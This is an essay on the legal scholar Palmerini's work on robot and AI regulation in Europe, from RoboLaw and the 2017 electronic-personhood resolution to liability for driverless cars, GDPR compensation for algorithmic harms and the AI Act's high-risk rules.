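Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist who entered the European Parliament in 2014, learned about RoboLaw at a workshop that autumn. The Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in 2015, according to a study for the European Parliament (2016). Delvaux chaired it and became rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting the report. In an interview with Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, she said RoboLaw had "laid the cornerstone of our work in the European Parliament".

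According to the European Parliament's *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (2017), a large majority adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. The resolution was a request for legislation rather than a law, because the Parliament generally cannot propose legislation itself. According to the Parliament's summary, the committee's report asked the Commission for a legislative proposal covering developments over the next ten to fifteen years, along with guidelines and codes of conduct. This mixture of binding rules and soft law is close to what Palmerini had recommended in 2014.

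The National Law Review describes the European Parliament (2017) resolution as based on RoboLaw's reports, but the Parliament departed from them in important ways. It asked for common EU definitions of smart autonomous robots, whereas the project had avoided a restrictive definition. Bertolini had dismissed speculation about a single code for robots as science fiction, yet the resolution's first recital mentions Frankenstein's creature, Pygmalion and the golem of Prague.

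Leenes and colleagues criticised the claim in the committee's report that Asimov's laws applied to designers and users because nobody could convert the laws into machine code. They thought this position was untenable if the committee meant legal rules in general, because a driverless car has to follow traffic rules and switch to different ones when it crosses from France to Britain.

Palmerini responded to the resolution in *Regulating Robotics in Europe*, published in November 2017 with the subtitle "a Perplexed View". In the abstract, she says she will discuss the resolution's scope and approach but does not explain what perplexed her. The section headings give some indication of her concerns. One is about whether robotics is a matter for European law at all, and another is about the criticism that RoboLaw was an example of "robotic exceptionalism".

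Exceptionalism in this sense is the view that robots differ enough from earlier technologies to require systematic changes in the law. The project is open to the charge because of its name and because Leenes and colleagues described their aim as a framework for a European "robolaw". But its proposals were more cautious than the name suggests. The researchers justified the special liability rules they proposed mainly by a device's benefits to people, not by the fact that it was a robot. The problem with this justification is that if a robotic hand deserves a no-fault scheme because it helps disabled people, an ordinary wheelchair may deserve one too.

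In her article, she also considers whether to fill particular gaps, regulate each sector separately or adopt a "horizontal" approach, which applies the same rules across sectors. In 2014 she had allowed for both rules on a single type of device and rules on a theme, such as liability, that concerns many devices.

### Electronic personhood

The most controversial part of the resolution asked the Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. Salardi and Saporiti (2020) describe the proposal as an extension of legal personality to autonomous robots. Delvaux had told Weng that it could be an option after legislators had dealt with more urgent problems such as self-driving cars and drones.

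The 2014 paper had already raised the possibility of legal personality for personal robots, on the model of a corporation. This appears in its summary, which the footnote does not assign to either author. Bertolini makes the argument in his chapter on liability. He imagines a care robot with its own capital, which earns fees for its services. Part of the money would go to the owner as a dividend, and the rest could compensate people whom the robot harmed. The robot could also make certain purchases or sales with its owner's authorisation. Bertolini stresses that none of this implies that the robot is an autonomous being, and he adds that insurance could achieve some of the same results.

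The best case for personhood is that it gives an accident victim an obvious party to claim against when she may not know whether to blame the manufacturer, the programmer or the owner. As SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* explains, the Parliament reasoned that the more autonomous a robot is, the less it resembles a simple tool. Personhood would also limit the owner's risk to the money invested in the robot, which might encourage people to use robots they would otherwise consider too risky.

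But this limit can leave the victim without full compensation. Suppose a robot with €50,000 in its account drops a patient whose injuries cost €400,000. If nobody else has to pay, she is €350,000 short. The law could require the owner to insure the robot for the full amount, but the insurance would protect her just as well if the robot were not a person. Legislators could also give her an obvious defendant by making the owner or the manufacturer strictly liable.

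Personhood might also reduce safety, because a manufacturer has less reason to correct a dangerous design if the robot pays for the accidents. In April 2018 more than 150 specialists in robotics, law and ethics urged the Commission to reject the idea. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do, and that the comparison with companies failed because companies are directed by human beings.

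Ruffolo (2020), in *Il problema della "personalità elettronica"*, thinks that people often overestimate the importance of a robot's duties, and that its possible rights or protections matter far more. The debate about rights and protections is separate, because a legal device for compensating patients gives no reason to think that the robot has its own interests.

Palmerini's contribution to the debate is an essay that the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists under 2020. Its title translates as "Subjectivity and artificial agents: a solution in search of a problem?", which suggests scepticism about personhood but not outright rejection. Her 2014 chapters do not propose personhood. She did write that technologies which help vulnerable people might receive a "peculiar legal status", but she was discussing favourable legislation for useful products, not rights and duties for robots. The doubt in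 her title seems justified for accident claims, because insurance and strict liability already offer simpler solutions. Personhood might be more useful if robots regularly traded on their own account, as Bertolini imagined.

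## Later work on liability for AI, data protection and the AI Act

After RoboLaw, Palmerini's main subject gradually shifted from robots that can injure people to software that firms use to assess and influence them.

### Roles after RoboLaw

In 2015 and 2016 she worked on DROIT (*Droni in Toscana*, or drones in Tuscany), a project funded by the Fondazione Cassa di Risparmio di Firenze. Her Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna biography lists DROIT among her research projects but does not indicate whether she led it. She also has a profile at EURA, the school's European Centre of Excellence on the Regulation of Robotics and AI, but no stated office there. Bertolini, her co-author from 2014, directs the centre. Palmerini is a member of the European Law Institute, an association that works on improving European law, and takes part in its special interest group on digital law. The biography gives no dates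 for either role.

In 2021 she co-wrote a paper on extra robotic limbs with ten others, most of them neuroscientists and engineers. Someone who wears a third arm has to control it with nerves or muscles that already serve other functions. The group examined how a person could learn to use the extra limb without losing some control over the natural ones. The subject is connected to her earlier interest in enhancement, since the extra arm does not replace a lost one.

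### Self-driving cars under the existing rules

Palmerini also wrote the chapter on self-driving cars in *Rapporti patrimoniali e nuove tecnologie* (2024), number 31 in a series of training volumes from the Scuola superiore della magistratura, Italy's national school for judges and prosecutors. She writes mainly about cars that need no human driver for most or all of a trip. At the time, Italy allowed these cars on public roads only for authorised tests, with a supervisor on board and four times the usual insurance cover.

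Palmerini thinks existing liability law is better equipped for driverless cars than many people assume. Italy's rules on traffic accidents began as special rules for a dangerous new machine, the car, and they put compensating victims ahead of preventing accidents. Compulsory insurance, which Italy introduced in 1969, strengthens this priority.

Palmerini examines which parts of Article 2054 of the Italian Civil Code still apply to automated cars. The first paragraph makes the driver liable. Italian courts already treat the person in the driver's position as the driver even if he is not touching the controls, and a German law of 2017 extends the term to anyone who activates an automated system. But a court would still have to find the driver careless, and reading a book in a fully automated car is not careless driving. The third paragraph makes the owner liable together with the driver, so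 it fails for the same reason. She therefore relies on the fourth, which makes the owner liable for damage caused by a defect in the car's construction or maintenance, regardless of who was at fault. The owner's insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

She thinks other rules suit these cars less well. The Civil Code has a strict rule for dangerous activities, but driverless cars should reach the market only after proving safer than human drivers. The rule that makes people liable for things in their custody assumes that they can control those things, but the user of a driverless car has no influence over a fault in its software.

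Her best argument is based on the likelihood that driverless cars will share the roads with ordinary ones for a long time. A pedestrian hit at a crossing should not have to find out whether the car was in automatic mode before she knows whom to sue. Under the existing system, she can trace the owner through the vehicle register and claim from the insurer, which has the money and the experts to pursue the manufacturer later. This system could leave manufacturers with less reason to invest in safety. Palmerini answers that safer models would be cheaper to insure and so would sell better.

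Palmerini acknowledges that the fourth paragraph would require the pedestrian to prove the defect, while under the custody rule the pedestrian would have to prove only that the car caused the injury. It is also unclear what counts as a defect in driving software. Palmerini cites a crash in Florida in which a Tesla's autopilot did not distinguish a white lorry from the sky. A court could call the car defective because a human driver would have avoided the crash, or it could compare the car's overall record with that of similar automated cars. Relying on traffic law gives the victim an easier procedure, but it does not settle what counts as a defect.

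Traffic law also does not help an owner who is injured in his own car when no other vehicle is to blame, so he would have to sue the manufacturer. Palmerini regards a 2018 British law as a possible model because it makes the insurer pay both other victims and the policyholder.

She concludes that a single liability regime for all AI could replace sector rules that already work. She expects European legislation to be necessary for matters such as vehicle approval and data recorders, and does not object to it as such. She also thinks the traffic rules will eventually need revision, because putting liability on whoever has the vehicle will make less sense if people stop owning cars and buy trips from a fleet operator instead.

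### From who pays to what counts as damage

The debate on AI liability has concentrated on who should pay and whether the claimant must prove fault. According to its abstract, *AI Systems and the Issue of Liability* (Palmerini, 2023) reviews those questions and then identifies new types of damage as a critical problem that deserves more attention. Palmerini proposes the law on unlawful processing of personal data as a suitable framework for some algorithmic torts, meaning wrongs caused by an automated system that give a right to compensation. This framework would apply until a separate body of law develops, though she doubts that one necessarily will.

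The idea draws on two strands of her earlier work. The Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists essays from 2021 on automated decisions and on liability for unlawful data processing. Its newer list adds a 2024 essay on whether AI calls for "old remedies for new damage" and a 2025 essay on "the problem of (new) damage in algorithmic torts". The lists give only titles, and the newest entries date from 2025.

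Palmerini (2025) sets out the full argument in *Data protection law and the regulation of artificial intelligence*. Many of her examples involve no physical injury. An advertising system may never show a woman a job vacancy because it has profiled her wrongly. An online shop may charge a customer more because software predicts that he is well off or needs the product urgently. A social network may keep a teenager scrolling until her health suffers.

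Such cases are hard to bring to court because the victims often do not know that anything has happened. The woman cannot complain about an advertisement she never saw, and if every shop uses similar software, the customer has no normal price to compare with his own. The loss to each person may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, even if the total across society is large.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, gives these people a right to complain to an authority and, in some cases, a right to an explanation of a decision, but no right to compensation. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does provide a right to compensation, and Palmerini recommends using it more widely. The GDPR defines personal data and processing very broadly, so it applies to most systems that profile or make decisions about individuals. Article 82 covers financial and non-material damage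 and, as in the example of the leaked genetic test, does not require the claimant to prove carelessness.

### An illustration: a wrongly refused loan

In a hypothetical case, a bank's automated system refuses a woman a €20,000 loan because a credit agency has mixed up her records with those of a namesake who defaulted. She borrows elsewhere at a higher rate, which costs her an extra €1,800, and spends several months worrying that no bank will trust her again.

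Product liability law would almost certainly give her no compensation. Even if she could prove that the software was defective, which here means unsafe, the law covers only certain types of damage. The EU's 1985 directive covers death, personal injury and damage to property. The 2024 revision adds medically recognised psychological harm and loss of data, but financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone is still not enough. Her worry would have to develop into a recognised illness before she had a claim.

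Under ordinary fault liability, she would have to prove that the bank or the agency was careless and that this caused her a loss the law treats as unjust. The bank could reply that nobody has a right to a loan. Her case against the agency is stronger, though much of the evidence is on its computers. If she won, she could recover the €1,800. Compensation for the months of worry would be harder to get, because in 2008 the Court of Cassation allowed non-pecuniary claims based on constitutional rights only for serious injuries.

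Article 82 requires an infringement of the GDPR, actual damage and a causal link between them. The infringement here is fairly clear, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The agency would have to prove that it was in no way responsible for the mix-up. The €1,800 counts as material damage, and the worry may count as non-material damage.

The leading ruling on non-material damage is *UI v Österreichische Post*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 4 May 2023. As Palmerini recounts, a firm had used statistical projections from social and demographic data to group people by political affinity for election advertising. Its model associated an Austrian man with a far-right party, which he found upsetting and humiliating. The court held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, so he had to prove damage, but that the damage need not reach any minimum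 level of seriousness. The refused borrower could therefore claim for distress that might be too slight under Italy's general rules, if she could prove it.

Later cases established that a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse stolen data can justify compensation, but a purely hypothetical risk cannot. In January 2025 the EU's General Court awarded €400 to a German man because the European Commission had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States, leaving him uncertain about what would happen to his data. Few people would sue alone for so little. Palmerini sees a partial solution in Article 80 of the GDPR, which allows organisations to act for the people affected and lets member states extend this to compensation claims.

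Two other rulings would help the borrower find out what went wrong. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so the agency cannot simply answer that the bank made the decision. In February 2025 it held that people are entitled to a meaningful explanation of how such a system used their data. Palmerini interprets this as a genuine right to an explanation.

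The claim becomes much weaker if the agency's data are correct. The model might give the woman a low score because self-employed people were poorly represented in its training data. Every fact about her may be accurate, and the bank may have followed all the GDPR's procedures. She might then have no infringement to base a claim on, even if she would have repaid the loan. Palmerini accepts that the GDPR and AI harms overlap only partly, and points out that the AI Act requires data for high-risk systems to be representative as well as accurate. But that Act does not give the woman compensation.

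Stricter data protection could also hurt some borrowers. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, but credit-scoring software may work better with more. Palmerini favours a flexible interpretation of this rule that relates the amount of data to a legitimate purpose. Scores based on many variables can help people with no credit history, whom conventional scoring tends to penalise.

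### Gaps in the AI Act's high-risk list

The AI Act bans some practices, imposes detailed safety duties on "high-risk" systems and requires only transparency for certain others. An undated essay, *La regolazione dei sistemi ad alto rischio nell’Artificial Intelligence Act*, examines the high-risk category. It is almost certainly by Palmerini, because it cites her 2025 *Foro italiano* article with a phrase Italian scholars use when citing themselves.

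The high-risk category covers AI in products that already need an independent safety check under EU law, and systems for eight sensitive areas, including education, employment and access to essential services such as credit. A system in the second group can be exempt from the high-risk rules if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares for a human assessment. The company that supplies the system decides for itself whether it qualifies. Palmerini warns that these exceptions could leave the rule with little effect.

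She also notes that the category excludes recommendation systems on social networks, personal assistants on phones and the many apps that advise people on health, law or money. The Commission can add new uses to the list through a simplified procedure, but only within the eight existing areas. Her 2025 essay on wellness apps and the European Health Data Space, which the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna lists by title, concerns one of the excluded products.

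Some of the gaps are smaller than they look, because the same technology can fall into different categories depending on its use. A shop must tell customers if it uses software to read their emotions. An employer generally may not use such software on staff, and a police lie detector counts as high-risk. A chatbot that directs calls only has to disclose that it is artificial, but one that manipulates a lonely teenager may be illegal.

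Consumer law covers part of the remainder. In March 2024 Italy's competition authority acted against TikTok over the "French scar" challenge, in which young people injured their own faces. TikTok had repeatedly recommended the videos to the users who watched them most. The authority treated these recommendations as an unfair commercial practice because scrolling and staying on the platform count as consumer behaviour. Palmerini likes consumer law because a company cannot comply with it through paperwork alone. Its drawbacks are that it mainly protects consumers' economic interests and usually judges a practice by its effect on an average, reasonably careful consumer.

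She is also concerned about the AI Act's reliance on product-safety methods. AgID (2026), Italy's agency for digital administration, explains that under the Act's presumption of conformity, a company that follows the official harmonised standards may assume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Palmerini questions extending this model from physical hazards to immaterial ones. Engineers can test whether a lift cable will hold, but they have no comparable way to decide how much unequal treatment a recruitment system should be allowed to produce. She had similar doubts about private standard-setters in 2014.

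### Liability law in December 2026 and Bertolini's alternative

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It applies to products that reach the market from then on and expressly covers software. Courts will be able to order manufacturers to disclose evidence and, in some circumstances, to presume that a product was defective. These changes would help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car much more than a borrower refused a loan.

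The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have covered fault-based claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. Palmerini's chapter on cars, written while the proposal was pending, described it as much less ambitious than the Parliament's 2020 plan to impose strict liability for high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Many members of the Parliament criticised the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament wants to resurrect AI Liability Directive, with some fundamental changes*.

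Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, most duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

Italy passed its own AI law, Law No. 132 of 23 September 2025. The *Commentario tematico del Regolamento (UE) 2024/1689*, edited by D'Amico, Balaguer Callejón and colleagues, covers it alongside the AI Act. The law delegated further rules to the government, including rules on the burden of proof in civil claims, but did not itself create a general liability regime for AI.

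Bertolini (2025) wants to avoid such national measures. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study published in July 2025 for the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, he argues that different national rules will raise costs for companies and leave people with unequal protection from the same product. He considers the withdrawn directive worse than no legislation, because its complicated presumptions would have brought little uniformity and made a better law harder to pass.

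Bertolini prefers strict liability for high-risk AI. The victim would claim against a single operator, who controls the system and profits from it, and would not have to prove fault or a defect. The operator would insure the risk, include the cost in its prices and recover money from other companies where appropriate. Bertolini thinks the revised Product Liability Directive is inadequate because it still requires a defect and lets manufacturers escape liability for risks that nobody could have discovered at the time.

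For physical accidents, his proposal addresses the weak point in Palmerini's reliance on traffic law, because the pedestrian would no longer have to prove that the driving software was defective. Palmerini objects that a general regime may displace sector rules that work well, but legislators could reduce that risk by leaving compulsory motor insurance in place.

His proposal is less convincing for the harms that interest Palmerini most. If strict liability follows the AI Act's high-risk list, it will not cover most recommendation systems or wellness apps, which are not on the list. Credit scoring is on it, but a refused borrower would benefit only if the new regime compensated financial loss and distress as well as physical damage. Article 82 of the GDPR already does so in every member state, although the borrower still has to show an infringement of the regulation.
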